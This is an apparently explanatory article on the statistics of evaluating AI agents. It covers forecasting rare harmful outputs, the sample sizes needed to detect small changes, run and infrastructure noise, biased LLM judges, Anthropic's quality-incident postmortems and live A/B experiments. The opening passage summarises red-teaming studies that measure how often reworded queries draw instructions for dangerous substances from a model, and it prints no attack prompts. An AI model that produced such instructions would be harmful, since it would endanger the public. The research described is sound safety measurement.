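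Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the worst queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10<sup>8</sup>, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10<sup>4</sup>. The exponent has halved with ten times as many queries. If it keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 1 in 100, and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 1 in 10. This means that −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the worst query's elicitation probability, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, though not for all.

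In the main test, a model wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

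A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a line through ten points depends a good deal on which queries were sampled. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they took both sets of queries from the same source. The results therefore support forecasts about more customers of the same sort, but don't show whether the forecasts would hold for different customers.

Running each of the shop's 500 cases 100 times would also be expensive, since it would take 50,000 runs. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 by altering a copy of the model to give harmful answers more often, then weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and put more of the effort into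 partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods use the model's internal workings, which a team that rents its model through an API usually cannot see. Angell and colleagues also tested their method only on single questions and answers, so it still needs to be tested on agents.

Their results also show that a precise estimate for one wording may reveal little about another. When they had a model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target, one request's chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent in the worst wording. They forecast the worst risk among unseen queries well, but they had split the reworded requests at random into seen and unseen queries, so most of the unseen ones probably closely resembled a seen one.

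### How a fixed set ages

All these estimates assume that future conversations will resemble the sampled ones, which can stop being true within months. Hicke and Tomlinson found that between April and September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of Bing Copilot conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent. Most of the shift came from new users who wanted different things, while individual users barely changed their habits.

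Suppose an agent passes 90 percent of lookups and 60 percent of everything else. That change in traffic would lower its real pass rate from about 79 to 75 percent, but its score on a test set from April would stay at 79.

Use of Claude has shifted too. The ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of Claude.ai traffic between November 2025 and February 2026, according to The Decoder. PPC Land, covering the same Anthropic study, reports that coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations. The drop was 12 points in countries where students were on holiday and 5 points elsewhere, so some of the decline was seasonal and would probably reverse.

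The correct answers to a test set's questions can change over time. *EverydayBench* (2026) describes a test in which a judge checks agents' claims against live web pages. When the researchers regraded the same saved runs, the average score fell from 69 percent to 63 percent after 20 days and 61 percent after 30. Comparisons between agents stayed largely stable, so an ageing set may still show which version is better after its absolute score has become misleading.

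The tools that agents use also change over time. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated recorded calls to outside services, and only 33 percent of the recorded effects were identical. The figure was 90 percent for software development tools and between 19 and 25 percent for searches of academic and government sources. The services mostly still worked but returned different answers. A team can keep scores comparable by replaying saved responses, but the agent then works with out-of-date information. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, the saved policy and the answer key will both be wrong.

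Better models can also make a test set less useful. Once an agent passes every case, the set can show a decline but no further improvement. A better model may also find a good solution that the answer key leaves out. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking case because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

A team can keep its old set for comparing versions and regularly draw a new random sample to estimate current performance. It should run the same version of the agent on both, since otherwise it cannot tell a change in the agent from a change in the cases. If the shop's agent scores 74 percent on last year's random sample and 69 percent on this month's, customers may have started asking harder questions. But with 500 cases in each sample, a 5-point gap could still be due to chance.

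## The smallest change a test set can detect

A new version of an agent may score higher than the old one on a test set because it is better. It may also score higher because the cases happen to suit it, it had a lucky run, the judge graded it more leniently, or the machines were less busy that day. A larger set of cases reduces the error from the choice of cases and from random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct for a judge biased against the new version's style or a server that keeps cutting the new version off before it finishes.

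### Running both versions on the same cases

The usual method for computing error bars on such scores comes from Miller, who treats the test cases as a random sample from a much larger population of possible cases. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* cases, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The shop's agent passes 70 percent of 500 cases, so its standard error is 2.05 percentage points.

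Suppose the team tests the old version on one set of 500 cases and the new version on another. Chance affects both scores, so the standard error of their difference is √(SE<sub>old</sub>² + SE<sub>new</sub>²), or 2.9 points. The smallest detectable effect is 2.8 times as large, about 8.1 points.

The team can detect a smaller effect with the same number of runs by running both versions on the same 500 cases. If the set contains many easy cases, both scores rise and the difference between them barely changes. The standard error of this paired difference is √(SE<sub>old</sub>² + SE<sub>new</sub>² − 2*r* × SE<sub>old</sub> × SE<sub>new</sub>), where *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results. The correlation is 1 if they pass and fail exactly the same cases, and 0 if their results are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.05 points and the smallest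 detectable effect to 5.7 points.

Here is a result the shop might see:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 305 | 45 |
| **Old version fails** | 60 | 90 |

The old version passes 350 cases (70 percent) and the new one 365 (73 percent). The versions agree on 395 cases, so the 3-point gain comes entirely from the other 105, of which the new version passes 60 and the old version passes 45. If the versions were equally good, each of those 105 cases would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 17 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1 to 7 points. The team can't conclude much from this result. Even if the new prompt truly adds 3 points, a test with 500 paired cases would give a significant result only about 31 percent of the time.

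A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for many tests. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score, as a correlation of 0.5 implies for two models of similar ability. This pattern was less reliable for multiple-choice tests on which models did little better than guessing. All of Wang's data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for a judge's ratings of politeness.

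Run noise limits how often two versions of an agent agree, even when their prompts differ by only one sentence. In the statistical model that Wang fits to the data, two runs of an unchanged agent have a correlation of only 0.5.

### How many cases a small change requires

Rearranging the same calculation gives the number of cases, *n*, needed to detect an effect of size *d*. With a significance threshold of 5 percent and 80 percent power, *n* = 2.8² × *V*/*d*², where *V* is the variance of the difference between the two versions' results on a case. For the shop, *V* is 0.21 when both versions run on the same cases and 0.42 when they run on separate ones.

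| True effect | Cases needed, same set for both | Cases needed in each of two separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 660 | 1,320 |
| 3 points | 1,830 | 3,660 |
| 2 points | 4,120 | 8,240 |
| 1 point | 16,500 | 33,000 |

Under the shop's conditions, even a test set as large as the 4,832 cases Li and colleagues used for their deployed assistant could detect only changes of about 1.8 points or more. To reliably detect a 1-point improvement, the shop would need 16,500 cases, each with a way to score it.

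Miller suggests that a new test set should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. That number is slightly off because the example reduces the variance by a third for pairing, when the correlation of 0.5 that it assumes would halve it. The answer should be 727. But the example also assumes no run noise, and agents have a lot of it, so 1,000 questions are too few for the shop to detect a 3-point difference.

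The formula counts independent cases, and a test set may contain fewer of these than it has questions. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several of the questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this by treating each passage as a cluster, the standard error of the score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but rose by only 10 percent on RACE-H, another reading test.

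The shop would have the same problem if it made its 500 cases by rewording each of 100 conversations in five ways. If the new prompt helped or hurt all five wordings of a conversation equally, the set would be only as informative as 100 cases, and the smallest detectable effect would be 12.8 points instead of 5.7. If the differences between the two prompts' scores had a correlation of 0.5 within each group of five, the smallest detectable effect would be 9.9 points. Rewording is a good way to look for faults, but the team should calculate standard errors from groups of related cases.

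### What repeated runs can and cannot do

Random variation between identical runs can produce score differences large enough to look like progress. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings per model. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software repair benchmark. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, and the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points.

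Small differences early in a run can change its result. In two runs on one task, a model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task. One agent solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time.

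Bjarnason and colleagues also tried to remove the noise by running the agents at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The runs still differed, because the way servers round numbers and group requests can change the output. The noise was no smaller overall, and one agent's average score dropped from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. Miller had warned against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. A model that answers one question correctly 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time may always get the first right and the second wrong at temperature zero. The variation between runs then becomes a larger difference between cases, which is harder to remove.

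Running each case several times and averaging the results is a sounder method. If the team runs each case *K* times with each version, the standard error of the paired difference is √((*C* + *R*/*K*)/*n*). Here *R* is the variance from run noise and *C* is the variance from the choice of cases, which arises because the new version helps with some kinds of case more than others. Increasing *K* shrinks *R*/*K* towards zero but doesn't change *C*. If the shop ran its 500 cases a million times, it would know almost exactly how the two versions compare on those cases, but not whether the new version would lead by as much on another 500.

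The benefit of repeated runs therefore depends on how much of the variance comes from run noise. For the shop's 500 paired cases, the smallest detectable effects are as follows:

| Runs of each case | Half of variance is run noise | 80 percent is run noise | 97 percent is run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
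| Unlimited | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Wang found that variation between runs usually accounts for most of the noise when comparing two models, so repeating runs can help a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models typically has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if each model is run once on a separate set of problems. Testing both models on the same problems lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

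The last column of the table resembles an experiment in which Wang compared two models as they trained from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of cases was about a sixth as large as the standard error from run noise. With one answer per task, the difference between the models was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. It rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results over five successive stages of training. A change to the shop's prompt might be similar, since most of the agent stays the same. But if the new prompt helps with refunds and hurts with exchanges, the choice of cases will matter more.

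Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median run noise, a team needs to run each version through the test set 36 times to detect a 1-point difference. With 500 tasks, that is 18,000 task attempts per version. This total is close to the 16,500 cases in the earlier table, but it accounts only for run noise on a fixed set of tasks. A team could use the 18,000 attempts to learn which version is better on those 500 tasks, but it would need the 16,500 different cases to learn which is better on the whole population they came from.

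If new cases are cheap, adding them is a better use of the budget than repeating runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that, for a fixed total number of runs, run noise adds the same variance however the team divides them, while the choice of cases adds less as the number of cases rises. Suppose the shop can afford 2,500 runs of each version and 80 percent of the variance is run noise. Running 500 cases five times gives a smallest detectable effect of 3.4 points. Running 2,500 cases once gives 2.6, the same as unlimited repeats of the original 500 would give. Repeats make sense once the team has run out of cases, or if writing another case costs much more than running an old one.

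Mustahsan and colleagues also measured how the noise varies between tasks. They ran two agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use tasks. For a GPT-4o agent on the hardest questions, about 70 percent of the variance came from differences between runs of the same question. For a GPT-5 agent on the easier questions, the share was about a quarter. Each figure describes a single agent, so neither directly gives the share in a paired comparison. But the difference between them is a reason for a team to run a sample of its own cases several times before deciding how many repeats to use.

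Counting repeated runs of a case as separate cases makes the standard error too small. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in one of their formulas, although their later ones correctly separate cases from runs. For the shop, treating ten runs of 500 cases as 5,000 cases would give each version's score a standard error of 0.65 points. If 80 percent of the paired variance is run noise, the correct figure is about 1.6. The team can avoid the mistake by averaging the runs of each case and calculating the standard error from the 500 averages.

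### The machines the test runs on

An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory, processing power and time, so its score depends partly on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Engineers kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources, trying six settings. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded its recommended resources even for a moment, and the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting.

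Between the strictest setting and one with three times the resources, the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent. The success rate barely changed, because most of the agents that ran out of memory would have failed anyway. When resources increased further, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. With more memory, agents could use methods that would otherwise have failed, such as installing large software libraries instead of writing the mathematics from scratch, so the resource limit changed which skills the benchmark measured.

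The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, giving agents five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the test conditions are known to match. Its engineers have also noticed that scores change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they haven't measured this.

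A shop that tests the old version of its agent on Monday and the new one on Friday could blame the prompt for a problem caused by a slow order database. It can avoid this by alternating between the versions on the same machines, with the same limits. Alternating doesn't help if the new version needs more memory than the old one and the test machines have less than the machines that serve customers. In that case, the test limits have to match the conditions in which customers will use the agent.

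Teams also have to decide what to do with cases that never finish. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. If an agent solved 70 percent of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8 to 71.4 percent, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved. If only one version of the shop's agent crashes on long conversations, leaving out the crashed cases would remove some of that version's worst results.

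### A judge that treats the versions differently

An LLM judge can fail a good reply or pass a bad one. Its sensitivity is the share of good replies it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad replies it fails. Schultzberg works out how these mistakes affect the measured difference between two versions, using a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity.

Suppose 63 percent of the old version's replies are good and 65 percent of the new version's are, a true gain of 2 points. The judge passes 90 percent of good replies and 5 percent of bad ones. The old version scores 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37, or 58.55 percent, and the new version scores 0.90 × 65 + 0.05 × 35, or 60.25 percent. Both scores are too low, but the better version still scores higher, with a measured gain of 1.7 points. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain equals the true gain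 multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which here is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.85.

Even this kind of judge makes small effects harder to detect, because it shrinks the measured difference between the two versions and adds noise. If its mistakes on the two versions' replies are independent, the shop's smallest detectable effect with 500 paired cases rises from 5.7 to about 8.2 points of true quality, which cancels the whole benefit of pairing. In practice, the judge may make the same mistake on both replies to a case, which would make the loss smaller.

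The shop's new prompt makes the agent ask a clarifying question first, and the judge sometimes marks a sensible question as a failure to help. Suppose this lowers the judge's sensitivity to 87 percent for the new version, while it stays at 90 percent for the old one. The new version then scores 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35, or 58.3 percent, which is 0.25 points below the old version's 58.55 percent, even though its true success rate is 2 points higher.

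A larger test set makes this worse. With 500 cases, the confidence interval is several points wide, so the team would probably conclude that it can't tell which version is better. With a million cases, the interval would extend only about a tenth of a point either side of −0.25, and the team would confidently reject the better version. One known cause of such bias, which Schultzberg mentions, is that language models tend to favour their own output. This could matter when a team replaces its agent's model and either the old or the new one comes from the same family as the judge.

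The team can look for this bias by having people grade replies from both versions and comparing their grades with the judge's. To detect a drop in sensitivity from 90 to 87 percent with 80 percent power, people would have to find and check about 1,800 good replies from each version. A team that can do that much grading may do better to compare the versions directly, using the human grades. A smaller sample can still reveal a large bias. Schultzberg's rule for releasing changes on offline evidence also depends on the judge measuring effects on a stable scale.

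Graders that don't use a language model can also be biased. A hidden test that accepts only one of several valid fixes for a fault penalises the version of an agent that more often chooses one of the others.

### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. The company's usual checks didn't catch the problem, though they included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and release to a small group first. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives a detailed account.

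The first fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the earlier ones.

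On 25 August, a faulty setting on another group of servers caused the model to choose tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors. At about the same time, engineers released new code for choosing the next token. They removed an old workaround that they thought was no longer necessary, which exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes made the system discard the most likely token. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

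Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August as complaints increased. The reports seemed to contradict each other because the three faults affected different models and servers at different times. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company fixed or reversed the changes on most platforms between 2 and 16 September. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that Anthropic had found the root causes by 12 September.

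Anthropic says that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", and the first fault would have been hard to detect in its early weeks. Even if every request sent to the wrong server had failed, the score on a test set with one request per case would have dropped by at most 0.8 points. Detecting a drop that small would take about 26,000 paired cases, by the formula used for the shop. Agents make many requests per task, so the fault would have affected more of their runs, but Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and finished the task anyway.

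Noise is probably only part of the explanation, because a test that runs on unaffected servers can't detect a routing fault, however many cases it has. Anthropic didn't publish the evaluation scores from those weeks, so outsiders can't tell how much each problem contributed. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken systems, and it said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

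A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time because of changes to Claude Code itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company reduced the default amount of reasoning on 4 March to make the agent faster. Its evaluations detected slightly worse results, which the company accepted in return for the speed, but it misjudged how much the difference would matter to users. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after users disagreed with the tradeoff.

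The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug instead deleted the agent's earlier reasoning at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. More test cases would have helped only if some had included a long pause.

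The third change most resembles the shop's situation. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling the agent to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and its final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no decline. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3 percent drop with each of two models, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

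If that drop was 3 percentage points, a test on the shop's 500 paired cases would miss a drop that size more than two-thirds of the time. A team that runs many evaluations should also expect some false alarms. With 20 independent evaluations and no real change, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a significant difference. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how uncertain the 3 percent figure was, but it found the same drop with two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and gradually releases changes that might reduce quality. It gave these explanations after weeks of complaints, and Fortune (2026) reports that it rejected suggestions that it had not been open with users.

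## How live experiments on agents detect small effects

A drop of 3 percentage points is hard to detect with 500 test cases but easy to detect with half a million users. A live experiment is a cruder comparison than a test set because each customer usually uses only one of the two agent versions, but the much larger number of users makes up for this. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has added a feature for comparing agent versions on production traffic.

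### What to assign and what to measure

The team first decides whether to assign users, conversations or whole organisations at random. If the shop assigns conversations, a customer who writes twice may get both versions, which can be an advantage. In an experiment described in *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025), Fin deliberately slowed some of its agent's answers. Fin assigned conversations so that a customer who had a long delay would probably get the normal speed next time. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) also assigned conversations when they compared versions of OpenHands, an open-source programming agent. A user who returned to an old conversation got the same version as before.

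Assigning users is better if a change's benefit builds up over several conversations, as with improved memory for past orders. The team then has to group each user's conversations in the analysis, as it would related test cases.

Next, the team chooses one primary metric and writes it down before the experiment starts. If it waited for the results, it would tend to choose whichever metric had moved by chance. It also chooses guardrail metrics, which the change isn't meant to improve but must not worsen. Tabacof's guardrails for Fin include negative feedback, customer satisfaction, response time, error rate and cost per conversation. Fin's primary metric is usually the resolution rate. Making it harder to reach a human could raise that rate, but customer satisfaction would fall.

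### How long to run it

The number of users needed in each arm is

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the control's resolution rate and *d* is the effect the team hopes to detect, both as fractions. As before, the 2.8 gives 80 percent power at the 5 percent threshold. The 2 is there because chance affects both arms. For the shop, with *p* at 0.7, the formula reduces to 3.29/*d*².

| Users per arm | Smallest detectable effect | Paired test cases with the same precision |
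|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.1 points | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 5,000 |
| 33,000 | 1.0 | 16,500 |
| 500,000 | 0.26 | 250,000 |

The last column assumes one run per case and a correlation of 0.5 between the versions. The quiet shop's experiment is only as precise as a test set of 1,000 cases, twice the size of the shop's own test set. The busy shop's experiment is as precise as a test set of 250,000 cases, which is more than any team will write. Tabacof told The Experimentation Edge that offline evaluations usually have between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and that Fin's live experiments were less useful when it had fewer customers.

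Fin runs its experiments for whole weeks because Monday's customers differ from Saturday's. The quiet shop, with 200 conversations a day, should therefore run its experiment for three full weeks to fill two arms of 2,000 conversations each, then wait for the seven-day window to end. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 11 months, and by then the shop would probably have changed the agent several times.

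Experiments must also divide the available traffic unless their changes affect independent parts of the product, as Li and colleagues point out. If the quiet shop split its 4,000 conversations evenly among five arms, it could detect only differences of 6.4 points or more. Uneven arms also reduce precision. In the delay experiment, Fin left 90 percent of conversations alone and added 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds to 4, 3, 2 and 1 percent respectively, so that few customers would notice. With a million conversations and a 70 percent resolution rate, the smallest detectable effect between the 1 percent arm and the control would be about 1.3 points, five times as large as with an even split between two arms.

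### Checking the arms before reading the result

Before comparing resolution rates, the team checks that the arms are roughly the sizes it planned. Suppose the new version crashes in 100 of its 2,000 conversations, and those 100 go unrecorded. If it resolves 1,400 conversations, its true rate is 70 percent, the same as the control's. But its recorded rate is 1,400 out of 1,900, or 73.7 percent, and the difference from the control is statistically significant. The only clue to the error is that 100 conversations are missing. Statisticians call this a sample ratio mismatch, and Tabacof lists the check for it among Fin's most important metrics.

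A team with few conversations might dismiss unequal arm sizes as chance, even when they are a clue to a problem with the experiment. When software randomly divides 3,900 conversations between two equal arms, the arms differ by 100 or more about 11 percent of the time. Chance cannot explain a split of 500,000 and 475,000. A small team should therefore also count the conversations in each arm that started but left no outcome.

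When the team calculates the effect and its confidence interval, it counts every customer in the arm the software assigned them to. Leaving out customers who gave up early could remove the people the new version had annoyed.

### Changes that affect few conversations

Most changes to an agent make no difference to most customers. Suppose a new tool lets the shop's agent look up customs charges, which come up in 2 percent of conversations, and raises the resolution rate in those conversations by 20 percentage points. The overall rate then rises by only 0.4 points. Detecting that would take about 206,000 users per arm, because the other 98 percent of conversations add noise but no information about the tool.

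If the team compares only customers who ask about customs, it needs about 82 of them in each arm to detect a difference of 20 points. Roughly 4,100 users per arm will include that many. Offline, about 41 customs cases run on both versions would be enough, although the formula is only approximate for such small numbers. In general, if a change affects a share *s* of users, a comparison of all users needs 1/*s* times as many people as a comparison of the affected ones. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) calls the comparison of affected users triggered analysis. This analysis counts everything a user does after first encountering the change, since a good answer about customs may also affect what the customer does next week.

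The affected users are harder to find in the control arm, where the new tool doesn't exist. *Zero to Hero* (2021) calls this one-sided triggering. The shop could have a program sort each customer's first message by subject before either version replies, and then compare the two arms on customs questions alone. It should not compare the customers for whom the new version used the tool with everyone in the control arm, because people with customs problems differ from people with late parcels.

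Even a fair rule can fail if the team applies it later in the conversation. If the new version's questions lead more customers to mention customs, the two groups are no longer alike. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states the necessary assumptions that the version does not influence who counts as affected and does not change the results of anyone else. The team can partly test this by checking that the affected share is the same in both arms. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) likewise relies on sample ratio checks before comparing affected users directly.

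The same paper warns that affected users may be an unusual group. Suppose the shop has twice as many returning customers as new ones, and a change affects 50 percent of the returning customers but 10 percent of the new ones. The affected group then contains ten returning customers for every new one. The team should also convert the 20 points back into 0.4 before deciding whether the tool is worth its cost.

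### Cursor's experiment with code search

In November 2025, Cursor, which makes a programming agent, reported that a tool for searching code by meaning had small effects in live use and a larger benefit offline. *Improving agent with semantic search*, by Heule, Jia and Jain, compared the agent with and without the tool. Both versions could still search for exact text. On a test set of questions about codebases, with known answers, the tool raised accuracy by 12.5 percent on average, and by 6.5 to 23.5 percent depending on the model.

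In the live experiment, both groups used the same model. With the tool, the agent's code was 0.3 percent more likely to remain in users' codebases, and 2.6 percent more likely in codebases of 1,000 files or more. Without it, users made 2.2 percent more follow-up requests that showed dissatisfaction.

Heule and colleagues explain that the live effect is smaller because not all requests require a search. The larger effect in large codebases fits this explanation, but it probably doesn't account for the whole difference. If requests that needed a search got the full offline gain and the others got none, an overall effect of 0.3 percent would mean that only 2.4 percent of requests needed a search, which seems too few for a programming agent. The two tests also measured different things. An agent might answer questions about a codebase more accurately without people keeping much more of its code,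 since they may have kept most of it anyway.

Cursor gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and doesn't say whether its percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Suppose 10 percent of requests normally show dissatisfaction and the 2.2 percent is a relative increase, so the rate rises to 10.22 percent. Detecting this would take about 290,000 requests per arm. Cursor may well have had that many, but most products don't. GitHub later gave its own coding agent a similar tool. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that tasks took 2 percent less time with no change in quality, but doesn't say whether real users took part in the test.

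Fin found a similar pattern when it replaced the model that ranks help-page passages for its agent. *How We Built a World-Class Reranker for Fin* (Yarullin, 2025) reports gains of 13 to 23 percent on four ranking measures on a fixed set of 3,000 queries. When Fin replayed 1,500 past conversations, two measures of whether the agent received the passages it needed improved by 6 and 3 percent. A live experiment on 1.5 million conversations then showed a significant rise in the resolution rate (*p* < 0.01). Fin does not disclose the size of the rise. If the two arms were equal in size and the resolution rate was near 70 percent, a rise of only 0.2 percentage points would give a *p*-value below 0.01.

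### Adjusting for earlier behaviour

Some customers have problems that almost any agent could resolve, and by chance one arm will get more of them. A team with records from before the experiment can correct for this using CUPED, short for Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data. It replaces each user's outcome *Y* with

*Y* − *θ*(*X* − *X̄*), where *θ* = cov(*X*, *Y*)/var(*X*)

Here *X* is the same user's result before the experiment, *X̄* is the average of *X* across all users in the experiment, and *θ* is the slope of the line that best predicts *Y* from *X*.

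Suppose the resolution rate is 3 points higher in the new version's arm than in the control arm, but customers in the new version's arm already had a rate 2 points higher last month, before any of them used the new version. If *θ* is 0.5, this earlier difference accounts for 1 point, and the adjusted effect is 2 points. The adjustment is fair because the new version can't have changed last month's results. Adjusting for the length of the current conversation, which the new version could change, might subtract part of the effect the team is trying to measure.

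CUPED multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between *X* and *Y*. Deng, Xu and colleagues halved the variance of experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, which is as good as doubling the number of users. That takes a correlation of about 0.7. A support agent is likely to benefit less, because many customers have never written before, and how a conversation about a late parcel went is a poor predictor of how a later one about a broken kettle will go. With a correlation of 0.3, the quiet shop's smallest detectable effect would fall only from 4.1 to 3.9 points. The subject of the customer's first message may be a better predictor, and the team can safely use it because the customer writes that message before the agent does anything.

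Companies calculate *θ* in different ways. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that Booking, Statsig and Walmart estimate a single value from everyone in the experiment. Using a single value can make the result less precise if the change affects some users much more than others. At ByteDance, the adjustment more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1 percent of experiments. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate *θ* for each arm, which in large samples should never be less precise than no adjustment. In experiments with more than two arms, they advise calculating *X̄* from all the arms together, even when comparing only two.

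### Predicting the missing ratings

Users' ratings are direct evidence of what people think of an agent, but few people give them. In the OpenHands experiments, users rated about 5 percent of sessions, or 1,747 in all. At that rate, the quiet shop's 2,000 customers per arm would leave about 100 ratings per arm. If ratings out of five have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the shop could reliably detect only differences of about half a star or more.

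Chen and colleagues therefore used the unrated sessions as well, with a method called prediction-powered inference. They trained a model to predict a session's rating from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to a repository. The estimated average rating for an arm is

average real rating + *λ* × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

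Suppose the rated sessions in one arm average 4.1 stars. The model predicts an average of 4.0 for those sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones. With *λ* set to 1, the estimate is 4.1 + (3.8 − 4.0), or 3.9 stars. The predictions are a tenth of a star too low for the rated sessions, but if they are equally low for the unrated ones, the subtraction removes the error. *λ* controls how much the predictions count. If the predictions are useless, the best *λ* is zero and the estimate is the average real rating.

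As with CUPED, the possible gain depends on a correlation *r*, here between predicted and real ratings. If unrated sessions greatly outnumber rated ones, the variance is again multiplied by about 1 − *r*². Chen and colleagues' best model reached a correlation of 0.29, which should make intervals about 4 percent narrower. They report intervals almost 40 percent narrower, so something else must have contributed. The model may have been trained on some of the same ratings and fitted them better than it would fit new ones, which would make the intervals too narrow.

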